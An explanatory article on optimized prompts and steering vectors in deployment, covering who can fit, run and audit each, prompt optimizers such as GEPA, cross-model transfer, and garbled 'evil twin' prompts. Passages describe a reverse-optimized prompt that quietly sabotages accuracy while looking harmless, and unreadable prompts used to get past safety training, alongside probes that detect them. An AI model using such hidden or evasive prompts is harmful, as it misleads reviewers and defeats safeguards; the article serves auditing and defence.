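# Optimized Prompts and Steering Vectors in Deployment: Who Can Use Them and Who Can Audit Them

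## Hard prompts, soft prompts and steering vectors, and the access each needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one short piece at a time. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Someone who cannot retrain the model can still change its behavior, usually by putting instructions in front of the user's message, as nearly every company with a chatbot does. Other methods put fitted numbers there in place of words, or add numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. An artifact is any text or set of numbers that someone fits and deploys for this purpose.

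The developer trains and serves the model, the operator builds a product on it, and the auditor checks it from outside. Each has access to different parts of the model, which determines who can use a given prompt or steering vector and who can examine it later. If a chatbot starts writing oddly, the cause may be its weights, a paragraph of text or a list of numbers on a server, and its users cannot tell which.

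### From text to activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers), in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every vocabulary entry. The length of each embedding is the model's width. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, has a width of 4,096, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its model-serving software. The rest of the model receives only these vectors, not the token numbers. A model can also process vectors that correspond to no token, as explained in *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a manual page for the open-source model server vLLM.

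The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in a model of this size. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so each token position has a running vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes inside its layers as it processes text, and here the term mostly refers to the residual stream at a chosen layer. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

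### One style, three artifacts

Suppose an operator wants a model to write in a house style that nobody at the company can describe. The operator has only 50 short texts in that style to work from.

The simplest solution is to paste all 50 texts into every request and ask for more like them. This may well be good enough, and Zhengxuan Wu's *On representation steering* (2025) advises researchers always to start from a simple prompting baseline. But at 300 tokens a text, it adds 15,000 tokens to every request. Fitting an artifact compresses the 50 texts into something much smaller.

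A hard prompt is a sequence of ordinary tokens. To fit one, the operator needs a score, and a natural choice is the average log-probability that the model gives to the sample texts $t_1, \dots, t_{50}$ when the prompt $p$ comes before them:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in V^m} \; \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \log P(t_i \mid p)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $m$ the number of tokens in the prompt. With 128,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{102}$ prompts of length 20, too many to try. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) gives a method that uses gradients, which measure how the score would change if each input number moved a little. The method keeps a set of vectors that need not match any token's embedding. At each step it rounds every vector to the nearest real token's embedding, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unrounded vectors. After the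 last step it rounds once more to get a string of real tokens.

In their own style experiment, they fitted a text prompt to a few images in one style, then gave it to an image generator together with new subjects. The fitted prompts mixed real words, emojis and gibberish. They were also short. On one set of images, an eight-token prompt scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals, against 0.707 for a tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of keywords.

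A soft prompt drops the rounding. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a matrix $S$ with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, $d$ being the width, in front of the embedded input $X$, so that the model processes $[S; X]$. They froze the weights and let training change only $S$. For the house style the score can stay exactly as it was:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}} \; \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \log P(t_i \mid S)$$

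In a soft prompt, the rows of $S$ can be any vectors. The real tokens nearest to these rows are an unreliable guide to what the prompt does. Lester and colleagues found only marginal gains beyond 20 rows. At width 4,096, 20 rows contain 81,920 numbers, or about 328 KB at 32 bits each, whereas a hard prompt of 20 tokens is 20 integers. A training set of 50 texts of 300 tokens each contains 15,000 tokens, far fewer than the numbers being adjusted, so the soft prompt may pick up the texts' subject matter along with their style. A careful operator would hold back some of the texts to check for this.

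A steering vector acts further inside the model. At a chosen layer, the person running the model adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations $h$, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \bar{h}(t_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bar{h}(u_j)$$

Here $\bar{h}(t)$ is the average activation at that layer over the tokens of text $t$, and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are texts without the style. Fitting the vector therefore takes only averaging and subtraction. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) got usable vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", without gradients.

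The 50 samples are not enough, because the vector also depends on the contrast texts. If the samples are all about gardening and the contrast texts are not, $v$ will carry gardening as well as style. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from labeled Reddit comments and collected over 7,000 ratings of the steered text from 190 people. A moderate coefficient of about 0.15 strengthened the target emotion and kept the text comprehensible. The effect was large for disgust and fear but slight for surprise. They argue that such vectors can capture styles that are hard to put into words, which is what the house style calls for, but they tested only styles that have names.

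A steering vector for a model of width 4,096 has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 16 KB. Diallo and colleagues added a separate vector at every layer, which for a 32-layer model makes 131,072 numbers, more than the 20-row soft prompt has.

### Levels of access

Writers on auditing usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they do not agree on the middle term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use grey-box for a partial view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities, input embeddings or some activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator holds the logs and the prompts in force and sees none of the internals. Somebody with the second kind of access can simply read a hard prompt; somebody with the first kind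 may have no idea that there is one. It is clearer to go by what a person can send to the model and get back:

1. Text only. This is black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current evaluations by third parties.
2. Text plus token probabilities. The service also returns the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces (APIs), allows for up to 20 candidates, with support varying by model. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a user quotes an error message that refuses them for reasoning models.
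3. Embedding input. The person may send vectors in place of text. In vLLM this works only if whoever runs the server has switched it on, and the manual advises doing so only for trusted users, since a matrix of the wrong shape can crash the engine. OpenAI's page lists text, images, audio and files as message content, and no vectors.
4. Reading activations. The server returns the numbers from chosen layers.
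5. Changing activations. The person can add to those numbers while the model runs.
6. Full weights with gradients. The person holds the model and can compute anything inside it.

Standard vLLM doesn't support reading or changing activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds both, and *vLLM-Lens*, whose code is in a UK government repository, does the same for open-weight models of up to a trillion parameters. Users don't need a copy of the weights to read or change activations. With vLLM-Lens, they send steering vectors to the server over HTTP and get activations back in the response. A developer could offer outsiders this sort of access to a closed model without sharing the weights.

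Developers have reasons to be reluctant to give outsiders more access to their models. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out details such as a model's width from token probabilities alone, and that activations and gradients may expose some of its parameters. They think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain the risk.

### Fitting, running and inspecting

The access an artifact needs depends on whether someone wants to fit, run or inspect it. Fitting means producing the artifact, running means using it on a live model, and inspecting means examining its contents or comparing the model's output with and without it.

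| Artifact | Fitting | Running | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Weights with gradients; or text access (token probabilities help) for trial and error | Text only | The text itself; text access to rerun it |
| Soft prompt | Weights with gradients | Embedding input to the same model | The matrix; embedding input to rerun it; the embedding matrix to look up nearest tokens |
| Steering vector | Reading activations | Changing activations in the same model | The vector; changing activations to rerun it |

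Hard prompts have the largest difference between the access needed to fit them and the access needed to run them. Fitting one with gradients requires the model's full weights, but the result runs anywhere that accepts text. An operator can therefore fit a hard prompt on an open model and paste it into a closed service, though it may not work there. Soft prompts can't be moved between models this way. NVIDIA's documentation requires that embeddings come from exactly the model on the server, and Wen and colleagues point out that two models may differ in width and in what their embedding vectors represent.

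The entry for fitting a soft prompt has an exception. A search without gradients can work with embedding input and token probabilities, but it needs many more queries. Steering needs no gradients, so fitting takes little compute, but running it requires access that an ordinary text API lacks. Turner and colleagues list this among their method's limitations. An operator using such an API is limited to hard prompts unless the provider does the steering and sells it as a hosted feature.

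Auditing is harder than the table suggests, because every entry in the last column assumes that the auditor has the artifact. A regulator with text access to the finished product cannot open the operator's system prompt, even if it is written in plain English. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats this as the normal situation for outside investigators, who get further only if whoever holds the model cooperates. Because a hard prompt is readable text, an auditor who is given one can start reading it and can test it without special equipment.

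### Inspecting, documenting and attributing

Documenting means recording enough about an artifact for others to reproduce its effect. Attributing, the hardest of the three tasks, means showing which artifact, or which part of one, caused a behavior. Finding a suspicious sentence in a system prompt proves little unless removing it stops the behavior.

That test is an ablation, in which the tester removes one part and checks whether the behavior goes away. The tester deletes a sentence or a token from a hard prompt, or one of the 20 rows from a soft prompt. A steering vector has no obvious parts, since any one of its 4,096 numbers means little alone, so the simplest test sets $\alpha$ to zero.

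*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of frontier models, gives a good example of the zero test. The experimenters added a vector at layer 40 and had the model always choose its most probable token, so any difference between the steered outputs came from the coefficient and not from chance. The original responses came from a live serving system and the steered ones from a reference copy of the weights, so the run at $\alpha = 0$ also measured how much the two systems' outputs differed. Without it, the experimenters might have attributed differences caused by the server to the vector.

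A steering vector's average effect also does not show how it affected a particular output. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from seven types of training prompt all moved the model the intended way on average, but 29% to 43% of test samples moved the opposite way. An auditor who wants to attribute one bad answer to a vector has to rerun the same input with and without it.

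### The minimum record

A record of a hard prompt should include the exact characters, their position in the conversation, the model version and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of tokens is. If the server accepts token IDs, the record should include those too, because a tokenizer may split a nonsense string differently after someone copies and pastes it. OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs for identical requests, so one saved answer is weak evidence of a prompt's effect, and it is better to keep several. OpenAI's page gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, including the dated version `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. After that, outsiders will be unable to rerun a prompt on that model, even with a perfect record of it.

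For a soft prompt, the record needs to include the full matrix, the exact model, the matrix's position relative to any text, and the chat template, which is the markup a server wraps around each message. vLLM accepts embeddings through two interfaces, and the same matrix can produce different behavior depending on which one receives it. One applies no template, so the sender must build it into the vectors. The other adds the template itself, so the template appears twice if the sender has already included it. Ordinary logs may be of little help because, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the usage statistics can show zero prompt tokens when a request consists of embeddings.

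The record for a steering vector consists of the vector, the layer, the coefficient, the token positions and the exact model version. Each of these varies in practice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales the vector to length one before applying the coefficient, so its $\alpha$ can't be used with the unscaled vector. Turner and colleagues add their vector to the input of the chosen layer and only at the start of the prompt, whereas *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) injects the vector only while the model generates its answer. A record that gives only "layer 16, coefficient 3" could therefore describe several different interventions.

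The configuration file in Ko and colleagues' plug-in comes close to such a record. It lists the model, the steering method, the coefficient, the layers and the path to the vector file. Somebody can replace the file at that path, so an auditor would also want a checksum. Individual requests can also override the settings, and vLLM-Lens likewise applies steering separately to each request, even within a batch. Because the configuration file records only the defaults, the operator has to log the settings with each request to establish what was applied for any one user.

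The vector works the same without the texts used to make it, but they are still worth keeping. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but had similar average effects. "A vector for our house style" could therefore describe more than one vector, and an auditor who has only the 4,096 numbers cannot check whether they came from the 50 texts or from something else.

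## Prompts optimized through an API and moved between models

An operator who can only send text and read replies can still optimize a hard prompt by writing one, testing it and revising it. Software can repeat this cycle thousands of times, a process called automatic prompt optimization. A language model usually writes the revisions, so the result tends to be plain English, whereas a gradient search over tokens can return gibberish.

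The operator needs examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and a scoring rule $\mu$ that marks each reply between 0 and 1. The search looks for the prompt with the highest average mark:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $M(p, x_i)$ is the model's reply to example $x_i$ under prompt $p$. This score needs only the replies, whereas the house-style score used token probabilities. A mark doesn't show what to change in the prompt, so some optimizers also collect comments on the errors and have a language model revise the prompt based on them.

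### How an optimizer revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The optimizer splits the examples into a feedback set and a validation set. It scores the starting prompt on the validation set and puts it in a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the model with it on a few feedback examples.
3. It collects the replies, the marks and a written comment on each reply, such as a compiler's error message.
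4. It sends all of this, with the current prompt, to a second language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. It runs the new prompt on the same few examples and discards it if the score has not improved. Otherwise it scores the prompt on the validation set and adds it to the pool, with a record of which prompt it came from.
6. When the budget of queries runs out, it returns the prompt with the best validation average.

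In step 2, a search that always picks the best prompt so far tends to get stuck. GEPA instead finds the prompts that did best on each validation example, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and draws at random from the rest, favoring those that lead on more examples. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this gained 12.4 points on average over four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top scorer.

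The search takes many queries. Agrawal and colleagues' budgets ran from about 1,800 to 7,000 scored runs per task.

### The chess benchmark

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA with five other optimizers on 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for fitting and half for testing. The model gets the position as text, along with the side to move and a list of legal moves, and it solves a puzzle only if every move matches the reference solution. Every search began with the same instruction: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

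For optimizers that use written feedback, the software sorts errors into replies it can't parse, illegal moves, and legal moves that are wrong. Feedback on the last kind begins, "The move was legal, but did not solve the tactic." Other optimizers get only the score, and two of them add solved examples to the prompt without changing the instruction. Lesort and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash for optimizers that needed a second model to write revisions. The study covered eight target models and cost about $800.

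Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, going from solving 26.3% of test puzzles to 33.9% with SIMBA, an optimizer that can add both rules and solved examples. No optimizer raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that adds examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%. In 21 of 141 runs, the search found no better prompt and returned the starting one.

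### The same prompts on other models

Lesort and colleagues then took the best prompt from every model except Luna, whose best prompt was the starting one, and ran each unchanged on the other seven models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

The prompt optimized on Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The prompt optimized on Jev 1.13 raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. Jev is a weak chess solver, with a starting accuracy of 7.3%, and it picks a move from a list instead of writing text. Its prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best optimizer run directly on DeepSeek averaged 16.3%.

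The count of 31 needs some caution. Some of the improvements are tiny, since a gain of 0.18 points is one extra puzzle out of 559, and all 49 pairs come from seven prompts. Lesort and colleagues also chose each prompt for its best single run on the same test puzzles they used to measure transfer, which favors prompts that happened to suit those puzzles. Still, a prompt's gain on one model is clearly a poor guide to its effect on another. The gains may not extend to other uses of the same model either. When three of the models played up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish, the optimized prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves.

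Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, ran a similar transfer test on five reasoning tasks. Their optimizer, GRACE, revises a prompt from three successes and three failures at a time, and it shortens the prompt after five rejected revisions in a row. They fitted prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and ran them unchanged on two other models. They also fitted separate prompts directly on GPT-4.1, which shows how much of the possible gain the transferred prompts missed:

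| Average accuracy (%) | Starting prompt | GRACE prompt fitted on DeepSeek-V3 | GRACE prompt fitted on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9 | 85.2 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 |

On GPT-4.1, the transferred prompts gained less than a third as much as prompts fitted on GPT-4.1 itself. On one task that involves reasoning about what people know and believe, the transferred prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 87.0% to 82.5%.

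Agrawal and colleagues kept more of the gain. Their prompts fitted on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks by 9.0 points, against 12.2 for GEPA prompts fitted on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used this kind of transfer to save money by running the search on the cheapest model available and using the resulting prompt on a more expensive one. The transferred prompt matched or beat the one fitted on the expensive model in 36 of 48 cases.

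### Which parts of a prompt carry over

Oved and colleagues suggest that prompts fitted on weak models transfer well because they are more explicit. A weak model fails when an instruction is ambiguous, so the model writing the revisions has to spell everything out, and a stronger model can follow the result. The prompts fitted on weak models were longer, by a median factor of 1.29, and had more commands and prohibitions per thousand tokens, though Oved and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. The model that writes the revisions also matters. On an instruction-following benchmark, replacing a weak one with a strong one raised the target model's score from 39.5 to 54.6.

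The chess results fit this account loosely. Solved positions made up about 78% of the length of SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite. GEPA, which had the best average on Jev, writes long instructions in words. Lesort and colleagues did not test whether this difference explains the transfer results.

The clearest attempt to separate the parts comes from Amazon, where Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, worked on prompts that extract product attributes, such as a laptop's screen size, from catalog entries. They divide a prompt into three parts:

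- meaning: the definitions of the attributes and the rules for labeling them
- structure: the required output format, such as a JSON schema, and what to write when information is missing
- interface: the conventions of a particular provider, such as the chat template and how the system message frames the model's role

They report that the meaning transfers reliably, but the structure and the interface need adapting to each model. Their system therefore keeps the text that carries the meaning word for word and searches for new versions of the structure and interface. It rejects any candidate whose output breaks the schema.

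On text-only inputs, adapting the prompt this way beat reusing it verbatim by 0.5 to 1.5 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Prompts that experts wrote by hand for each model did about as well as the adapted ones. On Amazon's Nova Lite, verbatim reuse scored 75.1, automatic adaptation 76.5 and the expert prompts 76.6. These results are consistent with the claim that the meaning needed no rewriting, though none of the reported tests rewrote that part alone. The gains are small on average, but an output that breaks the schema can stop the program that reads it. In the chess benchmark, the surrounding software gave every model that writes text the same output format, so the transfer results don't reflect much of this problem.

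### What each party can do with a readable prompt

An operator who runs the search gets a version history with little extra work, because GEPA records each prompt's parent. Shi and colleagues print such a history for a task in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another. The starting prompt scored 89.3, and three revisions raised the score to 94.6. The optimizer then tried adding instructions about pronoun references and about telling facts from opinions, but rejected the change when the score fell to 92.9. A later, shortened version led to 96.4. An auditor with this log could see which changes the operator tried and why some were rejected. The auditor could also see that the evidence for each edit was thin. The scores move in steps of 1.8 points, or one answer in a set of 56, so each accepted revision rests on a single extra correct answer.

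Anyone who has a prompt's text can review it line by line, including the developer, who receives it with every request. Lesort and colleagues print one of SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite in full, with the starting instruction and three solved positions. Two of the answers give the move as a pair of squares, such as f8g8, and the last uses ordinary chess notation, Re3+. A reviewer who knows nothing about machine learning can notice the inconsistency and ask whether it matters. Oved and colleagues read their optimized prompts in the same way and found answers copied from the validation examples. A prompt that contains such answers will look better in validation than it really is.

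An ablation can also measure how much each line matters. If $s(p)$ is the average score under prompt $p$, the effect of line $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = s(p) - s(p \text{ without line } i)$$

*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) measured this for whole segments of optimized prompts. Removing the line that gives the model a role raised the score by 0.021 on SQuADv2, a set of reading questions, and lowered it by 0.074 on TEval, which tests the use of software tools. Removing the instructions on response format lowered the score on both.

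Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, automated the process with a method programmers use to find the cause of a bug. The software cuts the prompt into pieces and checks whether the model still gives the same output from one piece alone, or with one piece missing. It keeps whatever shorter version works, then cuts more finely, and stops when removing any remaining piece would change the output. On the worked examples in a prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas, it removed 65% of the characters on average. It tended to keep the labels and formulas and remove much of the explanatory prose. This was a case study of a single prompt, so the percentage may be very different for others.

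### Where reading goes wrong

A reader can see every line of a prompt and still be wrong about which ones matter. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added a few irrelevant facts to an ordinary instruction, such as that honey never spoils. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 76% to 10%, and most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. A reviewer would probably have considered the added facts pointless but harmless and approved the prompt.

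Conversely, a line that looks important may have no effect. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, lists studies that measured no effect on performance. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), one test prompt told the model to give a smaller answer to an arithmetic problem than the calculation suggested, but the model gave the correct answer in all five samples. The problem may be worse for safety instructions. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which covers 17 models, instructions about persona and format strongly changed the models' activations at some layers, while safety instructions barely changed them. The instructions with larger internal effects also tended to affect behavior more. An auditor who finds a safety rule in a system prompt therefore has evidence of what the operator intended, but has to test whether the model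 follows it.

Ablation can also miss lines that matter. If two lines do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so $\Delta_i$ is zero for both. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a long description of a person's patterns of behavior and examined 16 cases where it had greatly improved the answers. Replacing the sentence that seemed responsible with neutral filler changed the score by less than half a point on the judges' scale in 11 cases, and by more than one point in only two. Replacing the whole description with a wrong one did have an effect. The experimenters think other sentences repeated the same information, but they picked each sentence by its overlap in wording with the question and the text it was meant to predict, so they may sometimes have replaced the wrong one. Testing lines in pairs would catch simple repetition, but a prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs.

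### When the model changes and the text does not

Each of these measurements applies to one model. In Alfageeh and colleagues' study, the share of the prompt that could be removed ranged from 38% to 87% depending on the model, so a line that is useless on one model may be essential on another. When they ran the shortened prompts on other models, with the randomness setting at zero, 22 of 30 model pairs gave usable output. The prompt shortened on Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other five models.

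A model update therefore tests whether a prompt transfers, though the operator may not have planned such a test. Venkataraman and colleagues write that upgrades frequently break prompts already in use, because a new model may differ in its chat template, its default settings or how strictly it follows a schema. The prompt's text stays the same, so an auditor will find no edit in its version history.

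Their answer is to test each adapted prompt before the switch and to keep the last one that worked if the new one fails its checks or scores too far below a baseline. Falling back to the old prompt stops working once the developer withdraws the old model, so the operator should also store the scored examples and the old model's replies. The operator can then rerun the examples on the new model and see which answers have changed.

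## Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Unlike the optimizers in the chess benchmark, a gradient search over tokens doesn't have to return plain English. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used such a search on ordinary instructions and found, for many of them, a garbled string that makes a model respond in much the same way. They call this string the instruction's evil twin.

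### Finding a twin

The method starts from a known prompt $p^*$, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." Melamed and colleagues had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 documents in response. They then searched for the token sequence $p$ that makes those documents most likely. The search uses the same score as the house-style example, but here the researchers already have the prompt that produced the documents, so they can check how close the search came.

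The search changes one token at a time. Gradients give a shortlist of promising replacements for each position, and the program tries a sample of them and keeps the best. Melamed and colleagues started the search from either a string of arbitrary tokens or a readable guess from GPT-4, which received the 100 documents and suggested prompts that could have produced them.

They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

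$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

To estimate the divergence, the researcher has the model write documents under the original prompt $p^*$. For each document, the researcher subtracts its log-probability under the candidate prompt $p$ from its log-probability under $p^*$, and then averages the differences. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every document the same probability. The log-probabilities under $p^*$ do not depend on $p$, so someone who has never seen $p^*$ can still minimize the estimate by finding the $p$ that makes the documents most likely.

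For the soil prompt, the results were:

| | Prompt | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name two ways to aerate soil. | 0 |
| GPT-4's reconstruction | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 |
| Evil twin | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 3.7 means that a typical document is about 40 times less likely under the twin than under the original. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that would make each token only about 4% less likely, compared with about 18% for GPT-4's version. GPT-4's version left out the number two and added a mention of a garden. The twin still contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

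### How close the twins are

Melamed and colleagues repeated this for 100 prompts drawn at random from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, its result was closer to the original than GPT-4's prompt in 92% of comparisons. The search had an advantage here because it started from the prompt it had to beat. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it won 54% of the time. The original prompts are readable and have a divergence of zero by definition. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can work without being good English, but not that unreadable prompts work better than readable ones.

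Some twins are only partly unreadable. The twin for "Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening" still contains the phrase "difference between active and regular listening", with fragments of words at either end.

Two attempts to make the prompts more readable had little success. Penalizing unnatural text made them somewhat more fluent, but in 70% of comparisons they were further from the original than the unpenalized prompts. Limiting the search to tokens found in ordinary English text removed most of the odd characters and didn't significantly change how close the prompts were to the original, but they were still garbled.

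A twin with a low divergence can also behave in ways that the original prompt would never cause. Suppose a twin gave the original's replies 99% of the time and did something entirely different the other 1%. Its divergence would be $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, far below the soil twin's 3.7. The average covers only documents that the original prompt produces, so replies that only the twin produces hardly affect it. To rule out such replies, an auditor would have to sample many replies from the twin itself.

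### Twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B and ran them on 14 models, some of them commercial. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 3 on how well it answered the original prompt. On Vicuna-7B, 71 of the 100 twins got the top grade, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, the only model below 50.

The grade is a looser test than the divergence, since a reply can answer a question well and still differ from what the original prompt would have produced. These searches also started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so the English words that remain in the prompts may explain much of the transfer.

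A second test used the Pythia models, which differ only in size, and started the search from arbitrary tokens. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, twins found on the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 28.5, against 19.7 for twins found on the large model directly. The gap was smaller in the other direction. On the small model, twins found on the large one averaged 18.0, against 13.3 for twins found on the small model directly. Oved and colleagues' readable prompts, by contrast, transferred well from weak models to strong ones.

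Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of how much the surviving words contribute in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used two open models to search for unreadable strings that the models could translate back into a given sentence. They then asked other models questions about the sentence, providing only the string. GPT-4o answered 88% correctly, compared with 98% when it had the real sentence and 61% when it had the sentence's words shuffled with some exclamation marks added. On simple math word problems, it scored 53% with the string, 95% with the real text and 25% with the shuffled words. Keywords therefore explain much of the effect, but the search adds something that a shuffled sentence lacks.

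### Which tokens do the work

The strange tokens in a twin seem to affect the model's output, even when the twin also contains readable words such as "aerate soil". Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word, and the replacements generally changed the output more in the twins than in the original prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed 208 of the ten-token prompts they had optimized to make Pythia-6.9B produce one exact piece of text. They first deleted every token they could without changing the output, which shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. They then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining token. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes,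 and others were keywords that only a closely related token could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

Deleting or replacing the last token, by contrast, almost always ruined the output, and that token often led naturally into the text that followed. One prompt contains the word "critics" among fragments and ends with an opening quotation mark. The model continues with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The link is easy to see after reading the output, but few people would predict a film review from the prompt alone.

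The same caution applies to the paper's test of human judgment. Its four authors marked the tokens that looked important, and those tokens were harder to replace, with a median of 2 substitutes against 15 for the rest. But they could see the output while marking them, and on a sample of 50 tokens all four agreed only 63% of the time.

Replacing a token can also reveal what it does. In one prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The tests gave similar results on natural prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten nearly all of them, removing 61% of their tokens on average. The last token was again the most important.

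Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured each token's influence across 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, along with a small model trained on children's stories. The score for token $i$ is the divergence between the prompt and the same prompt without that token:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-i})$$

One token, often a punctuation mark, usually had far more influence than the others. Most of the other influential tokens were nouns. The full stop at the end is the most influential token in both "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", where it scores 14.8, and its twin, which begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", where it scores 16.2. The twin's next most influential token, "Bee", scores 2.8. An auditor who ranks tokens this way may therefore learn mainly that the prompt ends in a full stop.

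For the two models whose training data they could search, they also found that twins use rarer tokens than natural prompts. They suggest the models saw these tokens too rarely in training to learn them well, which may make the tokens stand out in a gradient search.

### Detecting a twin from activations

Melamed, McCabe and Huang then tried to distinguish twins from natural prompts using the model's activations. At each layer, they took the activations at the last token, selected the few values that differed most between the two groups, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. The probes were highly accurate. The same method did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so the probes were probably detecting more than gibberish.

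They propose that a provider could use such a probe to flag a suspicious prompt before the model has finished processing it. Providers have their own reasons to want this, because attackers have used unreadable prompts to get past models' safety training. The study used one search method and small models, so the probes would need testing on twins from other methods and on larger models.

A probe can flag a twin without explaining how the twin works. Zeroing the numbers that distinguish twins from natural prompts changed the output about as much for natural prompts as for twins at most layers, so those numbers are not especially responsible for what a twin does.

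### What an auditor can learn from the text

As with any hard prompt, an operator can log a twin exactly, compare it with last month's version and ablate it one token at a time. The logged text is what the model received, whereas the words nearest to a soft prompt may describe something else. But the log doesn't record what the string is for. Melamed and colleagues know what each twin is for because they have the original prompt. An operator who fitted a string to 50 house-style texts has no original prompt, so the record should include those texts and the score that the search maximized.

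The checks need different levels of access:

| Check | Access | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare logged versions; look for odd characters and rare words | The text alone | Whether the prompt changed; whether a machine probably produced it |
| Delete or replace tokens and rerun | Text access to the model | Which tokens affect the output |
| Ask the model to translate the string | Text access to the model | A possible meaning, to be tested |
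| Compute divergence or influence scores | Probabilities for documents the auditor supplies | How much a change matters |
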